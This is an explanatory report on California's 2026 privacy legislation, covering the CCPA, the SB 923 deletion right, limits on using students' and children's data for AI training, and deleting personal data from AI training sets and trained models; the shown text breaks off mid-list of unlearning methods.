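# California's 2026 Privacy Bills on AI and Automated Data Practices

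## What was the law before, and which 2026 bills became law?

California's 2026 privacy bills are measures on personal data and automated systems that the state Legislature considered in the session ending August 31, 2026. Most change or extend a body of law centered on the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), the first general privacy law for businesses in any US state. The bills cover deleting personal data, the companies that trade in it, lawsuits over website tracking, privacy settings, children's online services, and software that employers use to monitor, discipline and dismiss people. Artificial intelligence (AI) is relevant because developers train AI systems on personal data and businesses use those systems to make decisions about people. Governor Gavin Newsom signed nine of the eleven main bills and vetoed one, a ban on selling sensitive data. The remaining bill, on prices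 set from personal data, failed without a final vote.

### What the CCPA covers

The Legislature enacted the CCPA in 2018, and it took effect in January 2020. In November 2020, voters approved Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act, which rewrote much of the law and added new rights. Most of the changes applied from January 2023.

The CCPA applies to a for-profit company that does business in California, decides why and how to process people's data, and meets any one of three tests:

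- its gross revenue in the previous calendar year was above $26,625,000;
- it buys, sells or shares the personal information of 100,000 or more consumers or households in a year;
- it earns at least half of its annual revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

The revenue threshold started at $25 million and rises with inflation every other January, so the current figure applies until January 2027. The CCPA covers a grocery chain with $40 million in revenue even if the chain never sells customer data. It also covers a small free app that passes the data of 150,000 Californians to advertisers. It does not cover local shops that meet none of the three tests, most nonprofits, or any government agencies. Some data is also exempt because federal law already regulates it, including much medical, banking and credit-report data.

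The CCPA uses "consumer" to mean any California resident, not just a customer. Since 2023 that has included a company's own employees and job applicants, which is why the law matters at work.

**Personal information** is information that identifies a particular person or household, relates to them, or could reasonably be linked to them. It includes names, email addresses, purchase records, browsing history, location, voice recordings, and the inferences a business draws to build a profile of someone, such as a store's guess that a shopper is pregnant. It excludes data that no one can reasonably link to a person and publicly available information, such as government records and what people have themselves made public.

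**Sensitive personal information** is a subset of personal information listed in the law. It includes government identity numbers, account log-ins, precise location, race, immigration status, religion, union membership, the contents of private messages, genetic and neural data, biometric data that a business uses to identify someone, and information about health or sex life.

**Selling** personal information means passing it to a third party for money or anything else of value. In 2022 the state's Attorney General reached a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, which had let outside companies track its website visitors in return for analytics and advertising services. The Attorney General treated that exchange as a sale. **Sharing** means only passing personal information to a third party for advertising based on a person's activity across different businesses' sites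 and services, whether or not anyone pays.

Both terms depend on who counts as a third party. A **service provider** is not a third party. It is a company, such as a payroll firm or a cloud host, that processes personal information on a business's behalf under a written contract. The contract must forbid it to sell the data or, with narrow exceptions, use it for its own purposes. Giving data to a service provider is therefore not a sale, and a person's request to stop sales does not block it. A "contractor" is a very similar category with similar limits. The same vendor receiving the same data can be a service provider or a third party, depending on what the contract permits and what the vendor does.

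### Rights, duties and enforcers

Under the CCPA, people can find out what information a business has collected about them, get a copy, have it corrected or deleted, and tell the business to stop selling or sharing it. A business may not punish them for using these rights. They can also direct it to limit its use of their sensitive personal information to what an average customer would reasonably expect for the goods or services requested, according to the statutory text on GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *AB 1542* (2026).

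The deletion right covered only information that a business had received directly from the consumer, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 923* (2026), a staff analysis for legislators. A business could keep data it had bought from someone else. The right to limit works only for people who ask. AB 1542 would have replaced that choice with a ban on most sales of sensitive data.

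Some duties apply whether or not anyone makes a request. A business must tell people, at or before collection, what data it collects, why, whether it sells or shares the data, and how long it will keep the data. It may collect and use data only in ways that are "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purposes it has disclosed or compatible ones. When it sells, shares or hands over data, it must have a contract that limits what the data can be used for, requires the recipient to protect the data to the CCPA's standard, and lets the business act to stop unauthorized use.

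Two public bodies enforce these rules. Proposition 24 created the California Privacy Protection Agency, now known as CalPrivacy, which writes the regulations and brings administrative cases. The Attorney General can sue violators. Individuals can sue under the CCPA only over certain data breaches, so they depend on CalPrivacy or the Attorney General to act on nearly everything else.

CalPrivacy also sponsors bills. In California, a bill's "author" is a legislator, while its "sponsor" is usually an outside body that proposed the bill and campaigns for it. CalPrivacy sponsored SB 923 to close the deletion gap, according to its *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026). The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947, one of the workplace bills, according to *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a review of the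 session by the law firm WilmerHale.

### The laws around the CCPA

Several of the 2026 bills amend related laws rather than the CCPA itself. One is the Delete Act of 2023, which governs data brokers, businesses that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. The Act gave Californians a single state website, the Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP), for sending a deletion request to every registered broker. Brokers had to begin collecting those requests on August 1, 2026, only weeks before AB 883 changed the system.

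The Legislature adopted the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) in 1967 to combat telephone wiretapping and gave injured people a right to sue, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690* (2026). Plaintiffs now sue over website tracking under CIPA, and SB 690 addresses part of that litigation.

AB 2246 replaces the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, which covered children, and drops the written impact assessments that the Ninth Circuit had found unconstitutional, according to Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026), a law firm's blog post. CalPrivacy had already written regulations on automated decisions at work, but they bind only businesses covered by the CCPA. SB 947 covers employers generally, including state and local government.

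### The limit that voters set

The Legislature cannot amend the CCPA as freely as it amends other statutes. Under the state constitution, lawmakers need voters' approval to change a law that voters passed, unless the measure itself permits changes. Proposition 24 permits amendments passed by a majority of each house and signed by the governor, provided that they are "consistent with and further the purpose and intent" of the measure, wording that the California Legislature's analysis of AB 1542 repeats.

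This makes the CCPA easier to strengthen than to weaken. An amendment that gives consumers more control easily fits the measure's purposes, while one that took rights away would invite a lawsuit on the ground that only voters could make the change. For this reason, AB 1542 ended with a declaration that it furthered the purposes of the 2020 measure. AB 2564 had the same declaration, although it would have put its pricing rules in a separate part of the Civil Code.

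Courts give such a declaration some weight, but it does not bind them. They start by presuming that the Legislature acted within its power, then examine the question themselves. In 1995, in *Amwest v. Wilson*, the California Supreme Court struck down an amendment to a voter-approved insurance law even though the Legislature had declared that the amendment furthered the law's purpose.

Proposition 24's limit does not apply to SB 690, which removes a right of individuals to sue under CIPA. CIPA is in the Penal Code, so the Legislature needed only an ordinary majority. Removing a right to sue under the CCPA would be hard to reconcile with Proposition 24.

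### From floor vote to statute

A California bill must pass both the 80-member Assembly and the 40-member Senate in identical form before it goes to the governor. If the second house amends the bill, it returns to the first house for a vote on the amendments, called concurrence.

SB 923 passed in the ordinary way. LegiScan's *CA SB923* (2026), a copy of the official history, gives the dates. Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on January 28. In April the Senate Appropriations Committee put it on the "suspense file", which holds bills that would cost the state money until the committee decides on them together, even though CalPrivacy had predicted only minor near-term costs. The committee released it in May, and the full Senate passed it 31–0 on May 27. The Assembly amended it twice and passed it 49–14 on August 26, and the Senate agreed to the amendments the next day. The bill reached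 Newsom on September 2, and he signed it on September 27. The Secretary of State then gave it a chapter number, which marks it as a statute.

To pass, a bill needs votes from a majority of all the members of each house, which is 41 in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. AB 2564 passed the Assembly in May with 42 votes and the Senate with 22, one more than it needed in each house, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2564* (2026).

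That second vote came on August 31, the last day the constitution allowed either house to pass ordinary bills. The Senate had amended the bill, so it needed another 41 votes in the Assembly before midnight, but the Assembly never held the vote. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that backed the bill, describes this as a choice in *Surveillance Pricing Bill Dies After CA Assembly Buys Into Small Business Fear*, while Gizmodo's *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk* describes a missed deadline. Either way, the bill is dead, though some trackers, including CalMatters' *AB 2564* (2026), still list it as pending. Alajaji (2026), in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, notes that 2026 was the second year of a two-year session. Unfinished bills do not carry over into the next session, so supporters would have to introduce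 a new bill.

Newsom had until September 30 to sign or veto the bills that reached him at the end of the session. Any bill he had not acted on by then would have become law without his signature. He had 1,160 bills to decide on, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law* (2026).

The Legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, but it has not done so in more than four decades. AB 1542 met that threshold in the Senate, which passed it 31–4 according to LegiScan's *CA AB1542* (2026). Its strongest Assembly vote, 44–19 on concurrence, was ten ayes short.

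### The eleven bills and their outcomes

AB 2561, on privacy settings, received no votes against it in three floor votes (LegiScan, *CA AB2561*, 2026). AB 883 received two votes against it, both at concurrence (LegiScan, *CA AB883*, 2026). GovBuddy's *AB 883* (2026) lists the bill's signing date.

The workplace bills met more resistance. SB 947 passed the Senate 29–9 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 947*, 2026), and the Senate later concurred in the Assembly's amendments, 28–10 (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). AB 1883 passed the Assembly 52–12 and the Senate 28–9 (LegiScan, *CA AB1883*, 2026). AB 1331 took the longest. It first passed the Assembly 55–15 in June 2025 (California Legislature, *AB 1331*, 2025) and won final passage on the last night of the 2026 session (FastDemocracy, 2026). All three became law on September 30 (GovBuddy, *AB 1883*, 2026).

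| Bill | Subject | Floor votes (ayes–noes) | Outcome in 2026 | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 923 | Deletion of personal information | Senate 31–0; Assembly 49–14; concurrence 36–0 | Signed September 27, chapter 482 | LegiScan |
| AB 883 | Data brokers | Assembly 75–0; Senate 39–0; concurrence 71–2 | Signed September 27, chapter 507 | LegiScan; GovBuddy |
| AB 1542 | Sale of sensitive personal information | Assembly 42–19; Senate 31–4; concurrence 44–19 | Vetoed September 27 | LegiScan; GovBuddy |
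| AB 2564 | Prices set from personal data | Assembly 42–21; Senate 22–14; no concurrence vote | Died August 31 | LegiScan |
| SB 690 | Lawsuits over website tracking | Senate 35–0; Assembly 66–0; concurrence 39–0 | Signed September 30, chapter 976 | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection; GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026) |
| AB 2561 | Privacy settings in apps and operating systems | Assembly 77–0; Senate 40–0; concurrence 79–0 | Signed by September 30 | LegiScan; Technology Law |
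| SB 947 | Automated decisions about employees | Senate 29–9; Assembly 53–14; concurrence 28–10 | Signed September 30, chapter 859 | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection; GovBuddy |
| AB 1883 | AI-based workplace surveillance | Assembly 52–12; Senate 28–9; Assembly concurred | Signed September 30, chapter 853 | LegiScan; GovBuddy |
| AB 1331 | Workplace surveillance in private areas and off duty | Assembly 55–15; Senate 28–5; concurrence 61–7 | Signed September 30, chapter 851 | California Legislature; FastDemocracy |
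| AB 2246 | Children's data and online services | Passed both houses | Signed September 10 | WilmerHale |
| AB 1709 | Addictive features for users under 16 | Passed both houses | Signed September 10 | WilmerHale |

The sources for these entries differ in small ways. For SB 923 and AB 883, the official history lists one fewer Senate aye than the roll call (36 instead of 37 and 39 instead of 40, respectively), probably because a senator added a vote after the clerk announced the result. The table uses the history's counts. WilmerHale prints AB 2246 as "AB 226", but its description makes clear which bill it means.

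More importantly, the votes listed for a bill were not all on the same text. When the Senate approved SB 690 by 35–0 in June 2025, the bill would have exempted a wide range of commercial data collection from CIPA. The version Newsom signed only moves one type of claim from private plaintiffs to the Attorney General. The summary at the top of GovBuddy's page still describes the broad exemption, although the statute printed lower on the page has the narrow rule. For any of these bills, the reliable version is the chaptered text, which the Secretary of State files.

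Published counts of the session's AI and privacy bills differ (24, 26, about 30) because each author uses different criteria for which bills to include. For example, the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) lists 26 and leaves out SB 354, an insurance privacy bill that Venable's *State Quick Hits California Privacy Law Update* (2026) includes.

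## What must a business now delete when a Californian asks?

The CCPA's right to delete covered only information collected "from" a person. SB 923 extends it to information collected "from or about" them, including data that the business got from someone else (bill text reproduced in CalMatters, 2026). The bill has no urgency clause or start date of its own, so it takes effect on January 1, 2027 under the state's default rule, according to Sourcepoint's *California's 2027 Privacy Bills Explained (SB 923, SB 690, and AB 2561)* (2026), a blog post from a privacy software vendor.

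Under the CCPA's old wording, a shopper could see an income estimate that a store had bought, have it corrected, and stop the store from selling it, but she could not make the store delete it. CalPrivacy pointed out in August that businesses already answered those other requests when the data came from third parties. The new deletion right also has no cut-off date. It covers whatever the business "has collected", including data it bought years before 2027, while a request to see data reaches back only to January 2022.

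### From request to deletion

The statute sets the main steps, and regulations from CalPrivacy (formally abbreviated CPPA) fill in the detail. The current regulations, CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), predate SB 923 and still define a deletion request as covering personal information collected "from" the consumer. The statute will override that definition, but most of the procedure stays the same.

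The business first checks that the person asking is the person the data describes. It cannot make someone open an account to file a request, though it may require existing account holders to use theirs. It may use information the person supplies for this check, such as a phone number, only for that purpose. If it cannot verify the person in time, it may refuse the request, but it must tell them that it is refusing because it could not verify them.

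A business has 10 business days to confirm that it received the request and explain how it will handle it, and 45 calendar days to respond. Both periods start the day the request arrives, however long verification takes. The business can extend the response deadline once, by 45 days, if it reasonably needs the time and explains the delay within the first 45 days. For example, if a request arrives on Monday, March 1, 2027, the business must confirm receipt by March 15 and respond by April 15, or by May 30 with the extension.

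A business can meet a deletion request by erasing the information, removing everything that links it to the person (deidentifying it), or combining it into group totals (aggregating it). It can delay this for backup copies until it restores them to an active system or next uses them for a sale, a disclosure or a commercial purpose. It may let people choose which data to delete, as long as it also offers a single option to delete everything.

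The business must also tell its service providers and contractors to delete the data they hold on its behalf, and notify every third party to which it sold or shared the data. The service providers and contractors must pass the instruction on to their own subcontractors. The business does not have to notify the company that supplied the data. A broker that sold a store an estimate of someone's income can therefore keep its own copy unless that person also sends the broker a request, which Californians can do through DROP.

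The business does not have to notify third parties if doing so is impossible or would take "disproportionate effort". Under the CPPA regulations, effort is disproportionate when the time or resources needed would significantly outweigh the foreseeable effect on the person if the business did nothing. The size of the business, the nature of the request and technical limits all count. A store would struggle to justify not notifying an advertising company that bought a customer's profile last month and still uses it. It would have a better case if it had sold a mailing list years ago to a firm that no longer exists.

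A business that relies on the disproportionate-effort exception must give the person enough facts to understand why it applies. A business that never set up an adequate process for handling requests cannot use the exception. In the statute, the exception most naturally applies to notifying third parties, not to deleting the business's own records. The regulations are less clear because they also list disproportionate effort among the reasons a business might give for denying a deletion request.

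### Keeping bought data deleted

If a store deletes everything it has about a customer, including her deletion request, it cannot recognize her in the next file from its data broker and adds her again. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, complained about this cycle in a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Consumer privacy requests* (2026).

Under SB 923, a business that got a consumer's information from another source complies with a deletion request by keeping a record of the request and "the minimum data necessary" to ensure that the rest stays deleted. The business may not use the retained data for any other purpose. CalPrivacy calls this data a suppression list. It might include an email address, or a scrambled version of one, that the business compares with each new file.

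A business that keeps the record must still delete the data, although this clause, read on its own, could suggest that the record is enough. The statute's general duty to delete still applies, and data can only "remain" deleted if the business has already deleted it.

The statute does not set how often a business must check new data against the list or how long it must keep the list, as Sourcepoint notes. Data brokers, by contrast, must process DROP requests at least every 45 days. A store that checked its list once a year would have a weak defense, since it could use deleted data for months after acquiring it again. CalPrivacy's regulations already require a business that corrects data it gets from brokers to make sure the next broker update does not overwrite the correction. The agency could adopt a similar rule for deletion.

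### A web form for online-only businesses

Most businesses must offer at least two ways to make a request, including a toll-free phone number. Businesses with a website must also take requests through it. A business that operates only online and deals directly with its customers has until now needed to offer only an email address.

From January, such a business must also provide an online method, such as a web form or portal, for requests to see, correct or delete data. When it announced the bill, CalPrivacy (2026) argued that a form guides people who do not know the law and collects the necessary information at the start. Online-only businesses still do not need a phone line. Sourcepoint considers the online requirement the least interesting change in SB 923 but the one most likely to need engineering work before January, because companies that rely on email will have to build something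 new.

### What a business may keep

SB 923 leaves the CCPA's eight exceptions unchanged. A business may refuse to delete information that it reasonably needs in order to:

- complete a transaction, honor a warranty, carry out a product recall, perform a contract, or provide something the person requested or would expect from an ongoing relationship;
- help ensure security and integrity, which includes preventing fraud;
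- find and repair errors in existing functions;
- exercise free speech or another legal right, or protect another consumer's free speech;
- comply with the California Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which governs how government agencies obtain electronic records;
- conduct public or peer-reviewed research, if the person gave informed consent and deletion would probably prevent or seriously impair the research;
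- use the information only internally, in ways that fit the person's expectations and the context in which they provided it;
- comply with a legal obligation.

An exception protects only the data that the business needs for the purpose the exception covers. The business must delete the rest, explain its refusal in detail, and use what it keeps only for that purpose. If it sells or shares personal information and the person has not already opted out of the sale or sharing, it must ask whether they want to.

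The exception for internal uses is potentially the broadest, but it is hard to apply to data a business has bought. The use must match what the person would reasonably expect from their relationship with the business, and it must be "compatible with the context in which the consumer provided the information". When a shopper enters her shoe size to get shoes that fit, the store can compare a later use with that purpose. If the store buys an estimate of her income, there is no such context, because she never provided the estimate to the store.

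A business might argue that this second condition applies only to data the person provided. That reading would give companies more freedom with data people may not know about than with data they knowingly handed over, an odd result for a law meant to extend deletion to bought data. A better argument is that the person provided the information to whoever first collected it, perhaps in a survey, and that this original context counts. But the business would then have to know that context and show that its own use is compatible with it, which many buyers could not do.

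In its findings, the Legislature says it intends to preserve businesses' existing authority to retain "certain personal information", for example to meet legal obligations or to resist fraud and other malicious activity. The examples don't include general internal use, but they are not a complete list, so whether a business can keep data for that purpose will stay open until CalPrivacy or a court decides.

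The deletion right does not cover publicly available information. This includes government records, what people publish themselves, and information a person disclosed to someone else without restricting the audience, if the recipient then made it available. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that this lets businesses keep data they scrape from the internet. SB 435, which the committee considered the same day, proposed to remove the last of these categories from the definition.

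### One customer's file

Senator Becker explained the bill with the example of a retailer that collects basic details from a customer and then buys demographic data and purchase histories to build a profile for marketing and pricing. His statement appears in the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Consumer privacy requests* (2026). The table applies the law to an imaginary customer who asks such a retailer to delete everything.

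| Information held | Old right | Right from January 2027 | What may stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her orders | Covered | Covered | Details needed for tax records, a pending delivery, a warranty or fraud prevention |
| An income estimate bought from a data broker | Not covered | Covered | A record of her request and the minimum data needed to keep the estimate deleted |
| The retailer's inferences, such as "expecting a baby" | Open to dispute | Covered, on the Attorney General's reading of "about" | Only what a specific exception protects |

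SB 923 does not change the rules for data about a customer's orders, because that data came from her. If a jacket she ordered is still in the mail, the retailer can keep her address until it arrives. The retailer can keep an invoice for as long as tax law requires, but cannot use it to choose which advertisements to show her.

The change is clearest for the income estimate. The retailer does not need to know her income to deliver a jacket or honor a warranty, and the internal-use exception fits poorly for the reasons above. The retailer might not have to delete the estimate if it came from a credit report, because the CCPA exempts much of that data.

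The inferences are a harder case because the retailer produced them itself and could say that it never "collected" them from anyone. The Attorney General's office rejected a similar argument about the right to know in *Opinion No. 20-303*. Bonta and Lee (2022) concluded there that inferences a business creates or buys become part of what it has "collected about" the consumer. They contrasted that phrase with information collected "from" the consumer. SB 923 now also puts "about" into the deletion right, so their reasoning easily extends to deletion.

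Under the opinion, an inference is personal information if the business draws it from the kinds of information listed in the CCPA and uses it to build a profile of the person. A guess that a customer is pregnant, made to show her baby products, meets both conditions. A nine-digit ZIP code that a store works out to deliver a parcel and then discards fails the second. An inference from public records can also count. If a retailer uses property tax records to guess that a customer is wealthy, it may keep the records, but the guess is personal information.

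This was the Attorney General's first opinion interpreting the CCPA, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Attorney General Issues Opinion Interpreting "Inferences" Under CCPA* (2022). Such opinions do not bind courts, but courts generally give them considerable weight. The opinion also allows a business to withhold an inference if it can prove the inference is a trade secret. Deleting an inference does not disclose it, so this protection gives the retailer little reason to refuse deletion.

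The retailer must then tell its email and cloud providers to delete their copies, and notify any company that bought her profile. SB 923 has no specific rule for AI models the retailer has already trained on her data.

### The advertisers' objection and the Virginia model

CalPrivacy sponsored the bill mainly because people who ask a business to delete their data expect it to delete everything. In its letter to the Assembly committee, the agency wrote that the narrower right could create "a false sense of protection". Data the business had bought stayed on its systems, where a breach could expose it. TechEquity Action, another supporter, told the Senate committee that businesses and data brokers could use the word "from" to refuse deletion requests, then use people's profiles for personalized pricing or sell them to companies marketing high-interest loans and gambling.

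A coalition that included the Association of National Advertisers, the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. The coalition mainly wanted businesses to have a second way to comply, based on Virginia's law, for data they get from third parties.

Virginia already gives people a right to delete data "provided by or obtained about" them, under the Code of Virginia's *Personal data rights; consumers*. An amendment in force since January 2023, listed in Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act*, gives a business that got the data from another source two ways to comply. It can keep a suppression record, as in California, or opt the person out of all processing except for purposes that the Virginia law exempts. A retailer that chose the opt-out could keep the income estimate in its database as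 long as it stopped using the estimate for marketing.

The coalition argued that its amendment would prevent confusion, work at scale and let businesses meet their fraud-prevention, security and legal duties. The last point is weak because the CCPA's exemptions, which the coalition acknowledged "presumably apply", already cover those duties. The point about scale is stronger, since marking a record "do not use" can be easier than finding and erasing every copy.

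The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted that opting someone out may be easier than deleting their data, but replied that the two are not the same. Voters had given Californians both rights, and the committee thought letting businesses substitute one for the other would conflict with Proposition 24. The risk of a breach supports the committee's position, because a hacker can steal a record that the company has stopped using. Oakland Privacy added that deleting everything should be quicker than sorting a file by source. That is a good argument against the old California rule, but it does not answer the coalition, because an opt-out would not require sorting either.

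The coalition also objected to publishing an email address for requests. It said that criminals collect such addresses for phishing and that AI makes their messages more convincing. It asked that businesses be allowed to offer either an email address or a web form. The committee answered that the law already required the email address and that the amendment would let companies continue to offer only that. Both of the committee's points are correct, but a company that would prefer to use only a secure form must still publish an address.

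Neither change made it into the law. The last amendment, which LegiScan dates to August 20, added the findings about businesses' existing authority to retain data. The findings may reassure companies worried about fraud prevention, but they do not change the duty to delete.

SB 923 moves California from a narrower deletion right than many states have to one of the stricter versions. Sourcepoint counts 24 comprehensive state privacy laws. Twenty already let businesses comply with deletion requests for third-party data by keeping a suppression record. Of those, 16 also allow the Virginia-style opt-out, and New Jersey allows outright deletion as the alternative. Only Delaware, Indiana and Maryland offer the suppression record alone, as California now will. A national company that built its system around Virginia's deletion right may already be able to find and remove bought data, but if it relied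 on the opt-out, it will need a different process for Californians.

Virginia still gives people a right that SB 923 does not, to appeal a refusal to the business. The business must answer in writing within 60 days and, if it refuses again, tell them how to complain to the state's Attorney General. Californians can take a refused deletion request only to CalPrivacy or their Attorney General. California's Department of Justice expects more work investigating and prosecuting violations of the wider deletion right, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *Consumer privacy requests* (2026).

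## Can people keep their personal data out of AI training?

No law from the 2026 session gives Californians a general right to keep their personal data out of AI training. To train a model, a developer runs huge numbers of examples through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* lists no bill that it describes as a general limit on training, but it leaves out AB 1159, which bans training on students' data. SB 1119, a chatbot safety law, restricts what companies may do with children's chats but does not mention training. Everyone else must rely on laws written mainly for other purposes, which help much more before a developer trains a model than afterwards.

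### Students' data

Newsom signed AB 1159 on September 10. It amends two laws that protect preschool and K–12 students online and adds a third for higher education (GovBuddy, *AB 1159*, 2026). About 2.9 million Californians in higher education had no such protection, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2026), the advocacy group that sponsored the bill.

The three laws apply to "operators", companies that run a website, app or online service that they know schools use and that they designed or marketed for that purpose. An operator may not knowingly use students' identifiable information to train generative AI or develop any other AI system. Under the California Legislature's *AB 1159 (Addis)*, training includes testing, validating and fine-tuning a model, a definition taken from an earlier law. The ban also stops an operator from using student records to build software that predicts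 who will drop out.

The protected information includes essays, grades, messages, search activity and voice recordings. If an education company sends essays to an outside AI developer that works as its service provider, its contract must prohibit the developer from using the essays for anything except that service.

Companies may still use deidentified data to improve their educational products, but they must first let the school review how they deidentify it. If the school finds the method inadequate, companies cannot use the data. However, schools do not have to review the method, and many will lack the staff to do it.

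The ban also has a possible loophole. Under a clause in each of the three laws, the list of prohibited acts does not prevent an operator from using information for "maintaining, developing, supporting, improving, or diagnosing" its own service. A company that sells an AI tutor could argue that training the tutor on students' essays improves the service. On that reading, the ban would apply only to models for other products.

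The wording of the clause would support the company, but the purpose of the bill probably would not. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1159* described amendments under which operators and their vendors could train generative AI only on deidentified data. The improvement clause also dates from the original K–12 law of 2014, and courts generally avoid reading an old general clause to defeat a newer, specific ban. A separate clause lets companies use identifiable data to adapt lessons to each student, so an AI tutor can use a student's past mistakes to choose the next exercise without training a model on them.

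AB 1159 does not cover general-audience services unless their developers designed or marketed them for schools. It protects a student who pastes an essay into a version of a chatbot marketed to schools, but not one who uses an ordinary chatbot at home.

Students and parents can sue an operator, which they could not do under the old laws. Those laws had produced one public enforcement action in a decade, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Governor signs PRC-Sponsored AB 1159 into law* (2026). A successful plaintiff can recover actual damages or $500 per violation, whichever is greater, and a court can add punitive damages or order the company to stop. But a student must have suffered "actual damages" to sue, and one whose essay went into a training set may struggle to show any.

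The plaintiff must also give the company 60 days' notice. An individual suit cannot continue if the company corrects the violation in that time or agrees to do so within a reasonable time. The statute does not define what counts as correcting unlawful training. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse argues that once student information has gone into a model, "there is no getting it back". If so, a company that stops using the data has not undone the violation, and a court would have to decide whether stopping is enough.

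The preschool and K–12 rules take effect on January 1, 2027, and the higher education rules on July 1, 2027. GovBuddy's summary gives the July date for all of them, but the statute applies that date only to the higher education chapter.

### Children's chats

SB 1119 covers companion chatbots, which are, broadly, AI systems that converse in a human-like way and can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from July 1, 2027, an operator may use or share the personal information it gathers from a child through the chatbot only as necessary to:

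- provide or maintain a product or service the child requested;
- protect users' safety, security or the integrity of the service;
- comply with the law or defend legal claims.

SB 1119 appears to rule out most training on identifiable chats, because a company can answer a child's question about fractions without using the conversation to build its next model. The company might argue that a chatbot needs regular retraining as part of "maintaining" it. But AB 1159, which Newsom signed the same day, lists "developing" and "improving" a service separately from maintaining it, and SB 1119 omits both words. The safety exception could still allow some training, such as training a filter to detect messages about self-harm.

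A company could also point out that legislators had considered an explicit ban on training in an earlier bill but did not include one in SB 1119. An earlier version of AB 1064, a 2025 bill, would have prohibited companies from knowingly or recklessly using a child's personal information to train or fine-tune the AI products it covered, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)*. The Senate later removed several of the bill's provisions and limited it to companion chatbots capable of specified harms, and Newsom vetoed that version, as the California Legislature's later analysis records. This history is weak evidence about SB 1119 because it concerns a different bill, and because a general limit on uses of data does not need to name each use it forbids.

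SB 1119 may protect some adults too. An operator that doesn't determine users' ages would have to give everyone the protections meant for children, including the limits on data use.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the data limits, though families can sue over several of the law's safety requirements. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Because the penalties depend on the number of affected children, a prosecutor would have less to gain from a case about adults' chats.

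### Deleting data from a training set

SB 923's wider deletion right does not mention AI, but a training set that a company stores is still a business record. If the CCPA covers the company and the set contains a person's information, that person can ask the company to delete that information.

Keeping personal data out of AI training is easiest with a chatbot's own conversation logs. The old deletion right covered them, and the company can find them through the user's account. From January 2027, the right also covers data the company got elsewhere, such as recordings of customer service calls that an AI developer bought from a retailer. If a caller asks the developer to delete a recording, the developer would also have to screen the next batch it buys for that caller's data before adding it to a training set.

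Finding one person's data can be difficult because a collection of billions of web pages has no customer number for each person, and thousands of people may share a name. The CCPA does not require a business to link information to a person if the business does not normally keep it in identifiable form. A request is more likely to succeed if it includes something exact to search for, such as an email address or the text of a particular document.

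The developer might also rely on the exception for internal uses that match a person's expectations. For chats, it could argue that users expected training because its privacy notice told them about it. That argument is weak if the user had turned training off. The exception also fits purchased data poorly.

The CCPA does not cover some data collections. Common Crawl, which compiles one of the web archives that AI developers use most, is probably exempt because it is a nonprofit. A company that downloads the archive may have its own duties, but much of the data is public.

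### Scraped web pages

The deletion right does not cover publicly available information, so a person generally cannot make a developer delete its copy of a newspaper article, a property record or a public blog post. For material from the person or from widely distributed media, the developer needs only "a reasonable basis to believe" that it is lawfully public.

Information does not become public in this sense just because a web crawler can reach it. If a hacker steals medical files and posts them online, nobody has lawfully made them public. A photograph that someone shared with a few friends remains protected if one of them leaks it, at least where the developer has reason to know of the leak. The CCPA also does not count biometric information as public if a business collects it without the person's knowledge. A developer could therefore keep a public photograph, but a face template it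 secretly extracted from that photograph to identify the person would still be personal information.

People can also remove a page or limit who sees it. This keeps the page out of later crawls but doesn't delete the copies developers already have.

### Deleting data from a trained model

Deleting a document from a training set does not change a model already trained on it. Under AB 1008, a 2024 amendment to the CCPA in force since January 2025, personal information can exist in many formats, including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

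Language models can reproduce personal data from their training text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2021) generated large amounts of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and checked passages that looked memorized against the model's training data. It recovered hundreds of passages word for word, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Models are more likely to memorize text that appears many times in the training data, so most documents cannot be extracted from them.

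AB 1008 and SB 923 together support the argument that if a model can produce someone's private phone number, the company holds personal information about that person and must delete it on request, regardless of where it got the number. The argument does not cover public phone numbers, because the exception for public information also applies to AI systems.

AB 1008 sets no threshold for when a model is "capable" of outputting personal information. The information might appear in answer to an ordinary question, or only after a researcher has tried thousands of prompts. A model might also guess a common birthday correctly without having learned it from any record. A person would at least want an example of the model producing their information, but few people have the skill to extract one if it does not appear readily.

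Even if the right applies, a company has to find a way to carry out the deletion. It has four main options:

- **Retraining.** The developer trains the model again without the person's data. This certainly removes the data's influence, but for a large model it can cost many millions of dollars, so nobody would do it for each request.
- **Training in pieces.** Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, divided the training data into separate parts and trained a small model on each. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model that used it. The developer has to plan for this from the start, and it fits poorly with the usual way of training one large language model on all the data.
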